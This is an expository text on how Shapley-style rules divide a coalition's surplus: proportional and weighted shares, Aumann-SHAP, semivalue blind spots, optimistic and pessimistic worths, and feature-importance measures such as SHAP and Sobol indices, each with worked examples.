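A weighted Shapley value divides every dividend in proportion to fixed weights, and the analyst has to supply them. Béal, Ferrières and colleagues (2016), in *The proportional Shapley value and an application*, take them from the game itself by using each player's stand-alone value:

share of player i = Σ d(S) × v({i}) / Σ v({j}),

where the first sum runs over every coalition S that contains i, and the second over the members j of S. In the opening game, with worths 3, 1 and 8, the shares are 6 and 2 instead of 5 and 3.

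Béal and colleagues illustrate the rule with farmers who pool their land and labour. Suppose two farmers own 3 hectares and 1 hectare. Output is proportional to the area farmed, and on all 4 hectares one worker would produce 4 and two would produce 8. Working alone on their own land, the farmers would produce 3 and 1, so this is the same as the opening game. The proportional Shapley value divides the 8 in proportion to the land each farmer owns, and they prove that this holds for any number of farmers.

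The weights also change with what each farmer can produce alone. If the larger farmer sells a hectare to the smaller one, each can produce 2 alone and the proportional shares become 4 and 4. Fixed weights of 3 and 1 would instead give 5 and 3.

In the example, the rule divides the whole gain according to land, even though both farmers work equally hard and output doubles because of the second worker. A farmer with almost no land would get almost nothing for the same work. The equal split gives the farmer with less land 3 instead of 2, which looks more reasonable if labour was the scarce input.

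Proportional shares are least helpful when members are productive only together. In the glove game, every stand-alone value is zero, so there is no ratio to use. In the running example, players 2 and 3 are worth nothing alone. If we gave them tiny positive stand-alone values to make the formula work, player 1 would take nearly all of the 30. Béal and colleagues require the stand-alone values to be all positive or all negative. Their rule, like the proportional split of v(N), is not additive.

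Machine-learning researchers need a version of the proportional rule that handles mixed signs. In *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues (2025) use the stand-alone values without their signs. Their games measure how much each feature contributes to the width of a model's prediction interval, the range that should contain the true answer with a chosen probability. They compute both the Shapley value and the proportional version. They have more confidence in the ranking of features if the two rules agree on it, and otherwise treat the case as needing a closer look. This is probably the safest use of proportional shares, since it doesn't require deciding which rule is right.

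In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi and colleagues make a more ambitious case for unequal shares, arguing that analysts should design the weights to suit the question. They can choose from the Harsanyi set or from the similar family of averages over orders of arrival. For instance, analysts who know the causal relations between features can use only the orders that respect them. If player 1 in the opening game must come first, the shares are 3 and 5.

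Their clearest example is a model that outputs x₁ + x₂, the sum of two independent features. A third feature, x₃, is correlated with x₁, but the model does not use it. The quantity to divide is the variance of the output. With a correlation of 0.8, x₃ explains 32% of the variance on its own but adds nothing once x₁ is known.

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
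| Proportional marginal effects | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Proportional marginal effects apply a proportional rule to the dual game, in which a player's stand-alone value is its last-in contribution. For x₃ that contribution is zero, so its share is zero. This is the better answer for someone who wants to know what the model uses, but x₃ does carry some information about the output, so zero is the wrong answer for someone who wants to know which measurements are informative. One can also keep the Shapley value and give x₃ zero by filling in unknown features with the marginal method, which makes x₃ a null player.

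Weights designed for a purpose can be manipulated. In the opening game, an analyst can choose weights that give player 1 any share from 3 to 7. A lender who wants to play down one feature's role could pick weights that do so and claim that they serve a legitimate purpose. The equal split is at least hard to manipulate, so unequal weights need a reason that the analyst can state before seeing the results.

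### Shares taken from the model

*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) derives the shares from the model's behaviour between two inputs, such as a rejected loan application and an altered version that the model accepts. The ordinary Shapley value uses only the endpoints, where each feature has its old or new value. Aumann-SHAP splits each feature's change into m small steps, treats every step as a player in a game that divides the pair's dividend, and adds up the Shapley values of each feature's steps.

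Take the model x₁x₂² + x₃, with every feature moving from 0 to 1. Features 1 and 2 have a joint dividend of 1. With one step each, they get half. With two steps each, there are six possible sequences of moves, and averaging over them gives feature 1 a share of 5/12. In general its share is ⅓ + 1/(6m). As the steps become smaller, the shares approach the integrals of each feature's effect along the straight path on which both features equal τ:

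feature 1: ∫ τ² dτ = ⅓, and feature 2: ∫ 2τ² dτ = ⅔, with τ running from 0 to 1.

Feature 2 gets more because squaring makes the output respond more strongly to it. Without the square, the method would return to half shares.

The shares of ⅓ and ⅔ that Belahcen and Mussard call the ground truth are only the exact values of their own integrals, and they depend on how a feature is measured. Suppose feature 2 is the side of a square plot, and someone records its area instead. The area also moves from 0 to 1, and the model makes the same predictions, but the interaction is now a plain product and the shares are ½ and ½. The equal split, which Belahcen and Mussard describe as biased, is the same whether the side or the area is recorded. Aumann-SHAP is informative if the path between the endpoints means something, such as a gradual change in a patient's condition, and if the features are on a natural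 scale.

The two methods usually rank the features in the same order. In a German credit dataset, the rankings differed for 17 of 138 rejected loan applicants, or 12.3%. The individual shares can still differ a lot. For one applicant, having a checking account and a clean credit history together created a gain of about 0.132. The equal split gives each feature 0.066, while Aumann-SHAP gives the account 0.114 and the credit history 0.018.

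A heart-disease example is more dramatic but weaker evidence. Three measurements have a joint dividend of 0.0103, and cholesterol's share is +0.0034 under the equal split but −0.0044 under Aumann-SHAP. Belahcen and Mussard warn that the equal split could misdirect treatment. However, the example compares one selected pair of patients, and the whole dividend is about one percentage point of predicted risk. Giving cholesterol a negative share of a positive dividend also takes the method outside the Harsanyi set, where every member's fraction is at least zero.

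They also ranked the pixels that turn a handwritten 1 into a 7, and changed them one by one in that order. The classifier favoured 7 after four changes with Aumann-SHAP and five with the equal split. Over the whole sequence, the two averages were almost equal, at 0.8928 and 0.8916.

### Leaving the surplus undivided

Any division replaces the dividends with one number per player, and different games can produce the same numbers. *What Semivalues Cannot See* (Fried, 2026) works out exactly what information is lost. A semivalue averages a player's contributions to coalitions, with weights that depend only on coalition size. The Shapley and Banzhaf values are semivalues, and so is the midpoint, which puts half the weight on the empty coalition and half on the coalition of all the other players.

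Fried's smallest example has four players. The pairs {1,2} and {3,4} have a dividend of 1, the pairs {1,3} and {2,4} have a dividend of −1, and all other dividends are zero. Each player belongs to one pair that gains and one that loses, so every semivalue gives everyone zero. Adding this game to a well-behaved one therefore produces a different team whose members get the same shares as before under every semivalue.

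| Coalition | Worth in team A | Worth in team B |
|---|---|---|
| Each player alone | 1 | 1 |
| {1,2} and {3,4} | 4 | 5 |
| {1,3} and {2,4} | 4 | 3 |
| {1,4} and {2,3} | 4 | 4 |
| Each trio | 9 | 9 |
| All four | 16 | 16 |

Both games are convex, and in both the Shapley value and the midpoint are 4 for every player. But a manager who has to split team B into two pairs can get 10 from one split and only 6 from another, and the manager can't tell this from the shares.

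This can happen only with four or more players. With three, the players' totals from pairs are enough to recover each pair's dividend. In the running example those totals are 21, 8 and 13, so the dividend of players 1 and 2 must be (21 + 8 − 13)/2 = 8. The loss grows quickly with more players. Fried proves that all semivalues together determine only the sum of each player's dividends at each coalition size, which is n² − n + 1 independent numbers out of 2ⁿ − 1. For ten players, that is 91 out of 1,023. Measuring the interactions of all pairs as well raises the count to 336, and recovering all 1,023 requires interactions among up to five players.

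The cause is the requirement to treat players alike. Fried proves that the weighted Shapley values for all positive weights together determine the whole game. If we give player 1 a weight of 3 and the others 1 each, the shares are 5½, 3½, 3½ and 3½ in team A, and 5½, 3¼, 3¾ and 3½ in team B. Trying several weights can therefore reveal structure that cannot be seen with any equal-treatment rule, even if none of the weights is especially justified.

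How much this matters for real models is less clear. Fried scores games by how much of their content semivalues can capture. Classic applications such as sharing airport costs score above 0.9, while random ten-player games average 0.089. Fried expects feature attribution to score closer to random games, but doesn't measure any trained model. The score also depends on whether Fried compares worths or dividends, and random games average 0.64 when dividends are used.

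In the forum post *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD* (2023), MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris propose reporting interactions as attributions in their own right. They write a model's output as the sum of its average, an effect for each input, an effect for each pair of inputs, and so on. If the inputs are independent, a pair's effect is its dividend when we average the output over the unknown inputs. For the product xy, the pair's effect is (x − average x)(y − average y).

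MacLeod and colleagues illustrate redundancy with a classifier that detects French. Replacing any single word of a long sentence with an English one changes almost nothing, but replacing them all changes the answer. In another of their examples, the output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The first input determines whether changing the second raises or lowers the output, so a single number for the second input explains little. They also hope that an unfamiliar interaction between a model's components could be a sign of unsafe behaviour that attributions to single components would miss.

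They concede that measuring every interaction takes a lot of work, and suggest a simpler check, which is to remove several components at once and compare the effect with the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. A difference proves that the components interact. If there is no difference, the interactions may be absent or may cancel, as they do in Fried's four-player game, where removing any one player or all four changes nothing.

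The practical objection to leaving a surplus undivided is that people often need one number per member. A streaming platform has to pay each artist, and a court has to decide what each defendant owes. A model with 20 features has 190 pairs and more than a million coalitions, too many for anyone to read through. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe a division as a summary of all the coalitions' worths, and a summary has to leave things out. A division can also be quick to compute. *A Polynomial-Time Axiomatic Alternative to SHAP for Feature Attribution* (Hiraki, Ishihara and colleagues, 2026) combines two simple formulas into a rule that gives null players nothing and closely approximates exact Shapley values on tabular data.

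A list of interactions doesn't settle priorities either. Someone who can collect only five of the 20 features has to combine the interactions into a score, and choosing how to combine them raises the question of shares again. The interactions are still worth keeping once the shares have been chosen. For team B, a report could give each player's share of 4 and add that players 1 and 2 gain 3 by working together, while players 1 and 3 gain only 1. A reader who prefers a different split could then recalculate the shares.

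## When the worth of the coalition itself has a pessimistic and an optimistic value

So far, every coalition has had a single worth, and the pessimistic and optimistic bounds have described how much of the surplus one member could claim. Game theorists also apply the two words to the worth itself, because what a coalition can achieve may depend on what outsiders do. Its pessimistic worth is what it can achieve if they leave it in a bad position, and its optimistic worth is what it can achieve if they leave it in a good one. The full group has no outsiders, so its two worths are equal.

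Suppose two firms each need the same machine for an hour. Every hour until its job is finished costs firm 1 five units and firm 2 one unit. If firm 1 goes first, the total cost is 5 + 2 = 7, and if firm 2 goes first, it is 1 + 10 = 11. Firm 1 should therefore go first, but the firms must still decide how much firm 1 should pay firm 2 for waiting. To apply half shares, we need to know each firm's cost on its own, which depends on whether it goes before or after the other.

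| Each firm assumes that it goes | Firm 1's cost | Firm 2's cost | Cost together | Saving from cooperation | Costs with the saving split in half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (optimistic) | 5 | 1 | 7 | −1 | 5½ and 1½ |
| Last (pessimistic) | 10 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 7½ and −½ |

Firm 1 pays ½ under the optimistic assumption and 2½ under the pessimistic one. Both payments split the saving equally, so they differ only because the two assumptions give savings of different sizes.

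### Choosing first or last

*Optimistic and pessimistic approaches for cooperative games* (Atay and Trudeau, 2026) develops a general model of such problems. Each player's revenue depends only on its own action, but other players' actions can change which actions are available to it. Atay and Trudeau call this effect a feasibility externality. It is negative if others' actions remove options, as when a firm takes a time slot on the machine, and positive if they add options, as when a house can connect to the power grid through a neighbour who is already connected.

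A coalition's optimistic worth is the most it can earn if it chooses before all the outsiders, and its pessimistic worth is the most it can earn if it chooses after them. The outsiders act as one group and maximise their own revenue. An older definition, the alpha game, assumes instead that they do the coalition as much harm as possible. In Atay and Trudeau's example, three players share a production facility where the first unit costs nothing, the second costs 1, the third 2, and so on. Player 1 values its first unit at 6 and its second at 3, so if it chooses first it earns 6 on the first unit and 3 − 1 = 2 on the second, for a total of 8. If it chooses last, the other two players will already have taken four or five units, leaving it a profit of 2 or 1. In the alpha game they could take six units, more than they have use for, and leave it with nothing. Atay and Trudeau reject such threats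 as not credible.

When externalities are negative, a coalition does best by choosing first and worst by choosing last. This needs a proof because the coalition could also split up, with some members choosing early and others late. In an earlier version of the paper, Atay and Trudeau (2024) show that splitting up is never better than choosing first, when every option is still open. It is also never worse than choosing last, because the early members can make the same choices they would have made later. The outsiders' preferred choice is then still available, so they make it as before.

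### Floors and ceilings for every coalition

A division in the core of the pessimistic game gives every coalition at least its pessimistic worth. The counterpart for the optimistic game is the anti-core, the set of efficient divisions that give no coalition more than its optimistic worth. Atay and Trudeau prove that every division in the anti-core of the optimistic game is also in the core of the pessimistic game.

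The proof is short. Take any coalition S, and suppose the other players choose first and S chooses last. Together they have carried out a plan that the full group could also have chosen, so

optimistic worth of the others + pessimistic worth of S ≤ v(N).

If the players outside S receive at most their optimistic worth, at least v(N) minus that optimistic worth is left for S. This difference is no less than S's pessimistic worth.

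In the machine example, the ceilings mean that firm 1 must bear a cost of at least 5 and firm 2 a cost of at least 1. The ceilings therefore allow firm 1's payment to be anything from 0 to 1, while the floors allow anything from 0 to 5. The payment of ½ satisfies both, but the payment of 2½ satisfies only the floors.

With negative externalities, there is always a division that gives no coalition more than its optimistic worth. In one such division, the group carries out its best joint plan and each player keeps its own revenue, with no payments between players. A coalition that chose first could have taken the same actions, so its optimistic worth is at least what it gets under the plan. In the example, firm 1 would bear 5 and firm 2 would bear 2.

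It is less clear that a division should respect the ceilings. Suppose 25 units of water enter a river in an upstream country and none enter further downstream. Using x units is worth 3√x to the upstream country and 4√x to its downstream neighbour. The best split is 9 units upstream and 16 downstream, which are worth 9 and 16, for a total of 25. Atay and Trudeau relate the possible worths to doctrines in international law. "Absolute territorial sovereignty" gives a country the water that enters its territory, and "unlimited territorial integrity" lets it use any water that would naturally reach it.

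| What a country can claim alone | Upstream worth | Downstream worth | Joint surplus | Half shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is left after the other chooses | 0 | 0 | 25 | 12½ and 12½ |
| The water that enters its territory | 15 | 0 | 10 | 20 and 5 |
| Any water that would reach it | 15 | 20 | −10 | 10 and 15 |

The optimistic worths in the last row cap the upstream country at 15, which it could get by using all the water itself, so it gains nothing by letting some flow downstream. The only division that stays within this ceiling and gives the upstream country the value of its own water is 15 and 10, which gives the whole gain to the downstream country. Critics have objected to the ceiling for this reason. Atay and Trudeau reply that the core of the pessimistic game also contains divisions that give the upstream country more, such as 20 and 5. That solves the problem only by dropping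 the ceiling, which seems right here, since a country's share from cooperating shouldn't be limited to what it could earn without cooperating.

### When outsiders help

With positive externalities, choosing first becomes the worst case for a coalition, because the others haven't created any extra options yet. If we use the worth from choosing last as the ceiling, the proof above works with the roles reversed, so any division that gives no coalition more than its ceiling also gives every coalition at least its floor. But such a division may not exist.

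Atay and Trudeau show this with a facility where production gets cheaper as output grows. The first five units cost 14, 9, 7, 3 and 1, and every further unit costs 1. Player 1 values two units at 6 and 3, player 2 values two at 12 and 6, and player 3 values three at 12, 8 and 4. Together they buy seven units and earn 15. If player 1 waits, the other two buy five units, and player 1 can then buy two at a cost of 1 each and earn 7. If player 2 or player 3 waits, the other two can't make a profit and buy nothing, so the player who waited earns nothing either. The ceilings for the three players are 7, 0 and 0, so at least 8 of the 15 can't be allocated to anyone.

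Choosing last may also fall short of a coalition's best case. Players 2 and 3 earn 8 whether they both choose first or both choose last. But if player 3 goes first and buys three units at a loss of 6, player 1 finds it worthwhile to buy two. Player 2 can then buy two at a cost of 1 each, for a profit of 16, so the pair earns 10 in total. Atay and Trudeau point out that this works only because player 3's purchase changes what player 1 does. If we raise the ceilings to reflect such tactics, a division that stays within them may no longer meet the floors.

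### Averaging the two games

One can calculate shares from both worths instead of treating them as limits. *Allocation Rules for Games with Optimistic Aspirations* (Carpente, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, 2013) gives every coalition a pessimistic worth that it can guarantee itself and an optimistic worth that it can reasonably aspire to. The pessimistic worth never exceeds the optimistic one, and the two are equal for the full group.

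In the paper's example, two players each choose between two actions. If both choose the first action, they earn 1 each. If both choose the second, the first player earns 10 and the second earns 1. Otherwise they earn nothing. Together they can earn 11. Neither can guarantee anything alone, so both pessimistic worths are 0. The optimistic worths are 10 and 1. The Shapley value is 5½ each in the pessimistic game, and 10 and 1 in the optimistic game. The Midpoint Shapley Value averages these values, giving the players 7¾ and 3¼.

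Efficiency, symmetry, additivity and the null-player property do not single out this average. We could put any weight between 0 and 1 on the pessimistic game's Shapley value and the remaining weight on the optimistic game's, and the resulting rule would have all four properties. The null-player property applies only to players who add nothing in both games, so it doesn't determine what to give a player who adds nothing in just one.

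Carpente and colleagues consider three replacements for it.

| Replacement for the null-player property | Resulting rule |
|---|---|
| A player who is null in one game gets half of what it would get if the other game supplied both worths | Midpoint Shapley Value |
| A player whose presence reduces every coalition's worth to zero gets nothing | Equal division |
| Such a player is charged the worth it destroys on average | Midpoint Shapley Value |

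To illustrate the first condition, suppose that three players produce 1 together. In the pessimistic game, all three are necessary, but in the optimistic game, players 1 and 2 can produce 1 without player 3. Player 3 is null in the optimistic game, so it gets ⅙, half of the ⅓ it would get if only the pessimistic game counted. Players 1 and 2 split the rest equally and get 5/12 each.

The other two conditions concern players who destroy worth. Suppose player 1 has a pessimistic worth of 2 and an optimistic worth of 4, but player 2 reduces any coalition it joins to zero. Equal division then gives both players nothing, because the full group is worth 0. The alternative is to charge player 2 for the worth it destroys. To calculate the charge, we choose at random whether player 2 arrives before or after player 1, and then whether to use the pessimistic or the optimistic worth. Player 2 destroys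 nothing if it arrives first and 3 on average if it arrives second, so it pays 1½ to player 1. Carpente and colleagues note that such a player could object to any charge, since it can guarantee itself zero by staying out.

Both conditions that lead to the Midpoint Shapley Value already include the factor of one half. With different weights, the first condition would give a different mixture. Carpente and colleagues choose equal weights because they see no reason to treat the two games differently. They also consider a condition that ignores the optimistic game only for players who are null in it, but together with the usual four properties, this would force the rule to ignore that game altogether.

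Atay and Trudeau suggest a bargaining argument for averaging. A coalition that arrives after the others have chosen could pay them to undo their choices. If firm 2 has already taken the first hour on the machine, swapping with firm 1 costs it 1 and saves firm 1 5, so both gain at any price between 1 and 5. At the halfway price of 3, firm 1's cost on its own is 5 + 3 = 8. Firm 2's is still 2, because it has nothing to gain from a swap when firm 1 is ahead. Splitting the saving of 8 + 2 − 7 = 3 equally gives costs of 6½ and ½, which is the Midpoint Shapley Value. The argument explains why an average might arise, but a firm with more bargaining power would get a better price, which would lead to a different average.

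Under this division firm 2 bears a cost of only ½, less than the 1 it would bear if it went first, so the Midpoint Shapley Value can give a player more than its optimistic worth. The same happens to the second player in the example with two actions, who aspires to 1 and gets 3¼. Carpente and colleagues accept this because they regard aspirations as goals for negotiation, but anyone who regards them as limits on the outcome needs a different rule.

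### When both games give the same shares

Averaging is sometimes unnecessary. Suppose three people claim 3, 5 and 8 from an estate of 10. A group that arrives first takes the smaller of its combined claims and the whole estate, and a group that arrives last takes what is left.

| Coalition | Worth if it arrives last | Worth if it arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0 | 3 |
| {2} | 0 | 5 |
| {3} | 2 | 8 |
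| {1,2} | 2 | 8 |
| {1,3} | 5 | 10 |
| {2,3} | 7 | 10 |
| {1,2,3} | 10 | 10 |

Whichever group goes first, the two groups take 10 between them. The games are therefore dual, so the Shapley value, which is self-dual, gives 1⅚, 2⅚ and 5⅓ in both, and averaging the two results doesn't change them. Atay and Trudeau prove that the two games are dual if and only if the total is still the best possible when any group chooses first and the rest choose second. The games in the machine example are not dual because the total cost is 11 if firm 2 goes first.

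Duality also connects the two meanings of "pessimistic" and "optimistic" by making a claimant's optimistic worth equal to its last-in contribution in the pessimistic game. For claimant 3, this is 10 − 2 = 8. The ordinary midpoints are 1½, 2½ and 5, which add up to only 9, so the midpoint and the Midpoint Shapley Value are still different rules.

An average can be misleading when the games are not dual. *The optimistic TU game in minimum cost spanning tree problems* (Bergantiños and Vidal-Puga, 2006) gives an example in which a line from a power source costs 10 to customer 1 and 100 to customer 2, and a line between the customers costs 2. The cheapest network costs 12. If neither customer can use the other's connection, their separate costs are 10 and 100, and under the Shapley value customer 1 pays −39 and customer 2 pays 51. If each can connect through the other, each has a separate cost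 of 2 and pays 6 under the Shapley value.

The average charges customer 1 −16½ and customer 2 28½, and it depends heavily on the price of a line that nobody would build. Bergantiños and Vidal-Puga reduce the price of such lines as far as possible without changing the cost of the cheapest network. Here the line's price drops from 100 to 10, both customers' pessimistic costs become 10, and the Shapley value charges each customer 6. They prove that this procedure always makes the two games dual and leaves the optimistic game unchanged. They prefer the resulting charges, although customer 1 could reasonably object that its line saves customer 2 a great deal of money.

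### Intervals from an uncertain model

A coalition's worth can also have a range because we don't know it precisely, as in *interval games*. *On convexity and solution concepts in cooperative interval games* (2018) treats these as situations where only the worst and best possible outcomes are known. According to *Cost allocations in interval inventory situations* (2025), the interval version of the Shapley value exists only for size-monotonic games, in which a larger coalition's worth is at least as uncertain as a smaller one's. It therefore doesn't exist for any game with optimistic aspirations in which the pessimistic and optimistic worths differ, because the full group's worth is certain.

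*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calculates ranges for feature attributions. A decision tree sorts cases into groups called leaves, and its prediction is the proportion of training cases in the leaf that belong to a given class. If 20 of the 60 cases in a leaf belong to the class, one extra case of unknown class would change the proportion to between 20/61 and 21/61. Zhu and colleagues keep the tree's structure fixed and imagine adding a few such cases. Because each feature's Shapley value is a weighted sum of the leaves' proportions, they can efficiently calculate how far it could move. Their pessimistic method places the extra cases wherever they would move each end of the range furthest, and their averaging method places them at random and averages the ends.

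Zhu and colleagues calculated Shapley values for one patient whom a tree classified as non-diabetic. The values for glucose and body mass index (BMI) were 0.137 and 0.130 in size, with pessimistic ranges of 0.133–0.141 and 0.122–0.135. Because these ranges overlap, they consider the order of the two features uncertain, but both are clearly above age, whose range is 0.053–0.073. They acknowledge that comparing ranges can be misleading, because BMI might reach its maximum and glucose its minimum under different leaf proportions. Calculating the range of the difference between the two features would be a stricter test.

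To check whether the ranges reflect real instability, they retrained each model 100 times on resampled data. In random forests, which average many trees, features with wider ranges usually had Shapley values that varied more, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.92 across four datasets. For single trees, the correlations were only 0.36 to 0.57. This supports using the ranges to find fragile attributions in forests, but doesn't show that the ranges are wide enough to contain the values from retrained models.

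As with the two worths of a coalition, the range comes from uncertainty about the game, and the Shapley value still divides every dividend equally. But in Atay and Trudeau's model, a firm's costs of 5 and 10 are both exact, and more data would not narrow the gap between them. In a tree, more training data narrows the range, and even the amount to divide is uncertain because the prediction can change. The middle of the range has no special status. For age, the Shapley value is 0.059 in absolute value, while the middle of the range is 0.063.

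Unlike the bounds on a member's share, these ranges do not reflect any dispute over how to divide the surplus, so they can be narrow even when that dispute is entirely unresolved.

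## Feature importance: main effects, total effects and the shares between them

When data analysts choose a feature-importance method, they also choose how to divide the surplus, often without realising it. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) sorts the common methods by how much of a feature's interactions each one counts. An interaction is an effect that two or more features have only together, and its size is the dividend of those features.

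A feature's pure effect excludes all its interactions. It is the change in the output when the feature becomes known before any other, so it equals the stand-alone value. The full effect includes every interaction the feature takes part in. It is the change in the output when the feature becomes known after all the others, so it equals the last-in contribution. Fumagalli and colleagues call the Shapley value a partial effect because it includes an equal share of each interaction.

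### Which methods count what

| What the method explains | Pure effect | Shapley value | Full effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction | Partial dependence | SHAP | Occlusion |
| Variance of the predictions | First-order Sobol index | Shapley effect | Total Sobol index |
| Accuracy | Accuracy gained from one feature alone | SAGE | Permutation importance |

Partial dependence holds one feature at its actual value and averages the predictions over the other features' values. Subtracting the model's overall average leaves the pure effect. Occlusion covers part of an image and measures how much the prediction changes. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much accuracy the model loses. SHAP applies the Shapley value to a single prediction, and SAGE applies it to the model's accuracy.

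Two analysts can therefore rank the same features differently without either making a mistake. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) prove in *GRANITE* that when two of these methods explain the same quantity and fill in unknown features the same way, only interactions can make them disagree.

Some methods count interactions more than once. Gradient times input, for example, multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the output with respect to that feature. For the model x₁²x₂ at x₁ = x₂ = 1, the slopes are 2 and 1, so the method assigns 2 to feature 1 and 1 to feature 2, although the output is only 1 and comes entirely from their interaction.

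### A worked example

Fumagalli and colleagues illustrate the three effects with the model

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃,

where the features are independent and each averages zero. A product averages zero unless all its features are known, so each of the five terms is the dividend of the features in it. When every feature equals 1, all five dividends are 1 and the output is 5.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
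|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure effect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.33 | 5 |
| Midpoint | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Full effect | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |

Under the Shapley value, feature 1 gets 1 from its own term, half of x₁x₂ and a third of x₁x₂x₃. The midpoint gives it half of each product, which is why the midpoints add up to half a unit too much.

The order of the rows depends on the input. If x₃ is −1 instead of 1, x₁x₂x₃ becomes −1 and the output falls to 1. The terms x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₃ now cancel in feature 1's full effect, so its pure effect, full effect and midpoint are all 1. Its Shapley value is 1 + ½ − ⅓ = 1.17, which is outside the range between the pure and full effects. For single predictions, those two effects don't reliably bound the Shapley value, even when the features are independent.

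### Experiments with the three effects

Fumagalli and colleagues tested a similar model, 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, on artificial data with a fourth feature that doesn't affect the output. They drew 10,000 cases, fitted a model with the correct terms, and explained its prediction for a case where all four features equal 1. They did this with correlations of 0, 0.5 and 0.9 between every pair of features.

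The correlation had no effect when a fixed baseline replaced the unknown features. Under the marginal method, which ignores the known features when it fills in the others, the highest correlation raised the pure effect of x₃ from 2 to 2.9. This happened because x₁ and x₂ still vary together when drawn from the data, so their product averages 0.9 instead of zero.

The conditional method produced a much larger change. At a correlation of 0.9, all four features had large and almost equal pure effects, including the one the model doesn't use, while the full effects were close to zero. The exact values for this model follow from the formulas for normal distributions:

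| Conditional method, correlation 0.9 | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ (unused) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure effect | 6.50 | 6.50 | 6.50 | 6.37 | 25.87 |
| Full effect | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Midpoint | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.30 | 3.19 | 13.13 |
| Shapley value | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.79 | 1.68 | 7.10 |

The amount to divide is 7.1, the prediction of 8 minus the average output of 0.9. Any one feature is enough to predict most of it, and once three are known, the fourth adds almost nothing. The midpoint attributions sum to nearly twice 7.1. The Shapley values sum to 7.1, but almost a quarter of that goes to a feature that the model ignores.

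Fumagalli and colleagues also trained a model on California house prices and measured how much each feature contributed to the variance of the predictions. Latitude and longitude had large pure effects and a negative joint dividend, which suggests that they partly duplicate each other. Median income had almost no pure effect but a large full effect, mainly through interactions with latitude and longitude. An analyst who looked only at pure effects would probably drop median income from the model. Using the midpoint avoids that mistake, but it gives median income half of any three-way interaction with the two coordinates, whereas the Shapley value gives it a third.

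The last example is a language model that scores the sentiment of film reviews from −1 to 1. Its input was the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", with words hidden by replacing them with a mask symbol. The full sentence scored 0.81 and a fully masked one scored 0.54, which leaves 0.27 or 0.28 to divide among the words, depending on rounding. The word "but" had a negative pure effect, meaning that it lowers the score slightly when all the other words are masked. Its full effect, the change from adding it when all the other words are visible, was positive, as was its Shapley value, because "but" interacts positively with both "bad" and "enjoyable".

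The midpoint of a negative and a positive number can have either sign, so it would reveal little about what "but" does. Reporting the pure and full effects separately is more informative here. However, a single sentence, which Fumagalli and colleagues wrote themselves, can't show how often such reversals happen.

Herbinger and colleagues try to make the pure and full effects agree, rather than choosing between them, by dividing the data into regions where interactions are weak. Suppose a model contains the term 3x₁x₂, where x₁ averages zero and x₂ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Over all the data, the pure effect of x₁ is zero and its full effect is 3x₁x₂. Among cases with x₂ = 1, both effects are 3x₁, and among cases with x₂ = −1, both are −3x₁.

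They applied this to models that predict hourly bicycle rentals. Rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so the effect of the time of day depends on the type of day. For three types of model, at most three successive splits of the data left only 3% to 6% of the original disagreement between pure and full effects.

Within such regions, it hardly matters whether a method counts none, half or all of each interaction. The drawback is that the variable used for splitting can disappear from the explanation. In a region containing only working days, for example, the working-day variable never varies and so has no effect, even though splitting on it made the explanation simple. Herbinger and colleagues also acknowledge that the splitting method needs many regions when effects change gradually.

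### First-order and total Sobol indices

Herbinger and colleagues prove that when features are independent, the average squared difference between a feature's full and pure effects equals the variance of all its interactions. Positive and negative interactions can cancel in a single prediction but not in this average, so bounds work better for the variance of a model's output than for one prediction.

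In sensitivity analysis, let Y be a simulation's output and X₁, X₂ and so on its uncertain inputs. The two standard measures, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, are

first-order index: Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

total index: Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y).

The first-order index is the fraction of the variance we would expect to remove by learning Xᵢ alone. The total index is the fraction we would expect to remain if we learned every other input. Mazo describes using first-order indices to find the input most worth learning, and total indices to find inputs that an analyst can safely fix at any value. An input's total index is zero exactly when the output doesn't depend on it once the others are known.

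This becomes a game if we define the worth of a set of inputs as the fraction of variance that learning all of them would remove. An input's stand-alone value is its first-order index, and its last-in contribution is its total index. In 2014 the statistician Art Owen proposed using the Shapley value of this game, now called the Shapley effect, to measure importance.

### Why the midpoint is an upper bound

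Plischke, Rabitti and Borgonovo (2020), in *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis*, a paper that the *SIAM/ASA Journal on Uncertainty Quantification* published in 2021, show that with independent inputs

Sᵢ ≤ Shapley effect of i ≤ ½(Sᵢ + Tᵢ).

The proof starts by writing the output as its average plus one term for each set of inputs. The term for a set A is the expected output given the inputs in A, minus the overall average and the terms of all smaller sets inside A. If the inputs are independent, each term averages to zero over any one of its own inputs.

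Now take the terms of two different sets. At least one of the sets contains an input that the other lacks. If we average the product of the two terms over that input first, the result is zero, so the terms are uncorrelated. The variance of a sum of uncorrelated terms is the sum of their variances, which means that the worth of a set is the sum of the variances of all the terms inside it, divided by Var(Y). The dividend of A is therefore

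d(A) = variance of the term for A / Var(Y),

and a variance can't be negative.

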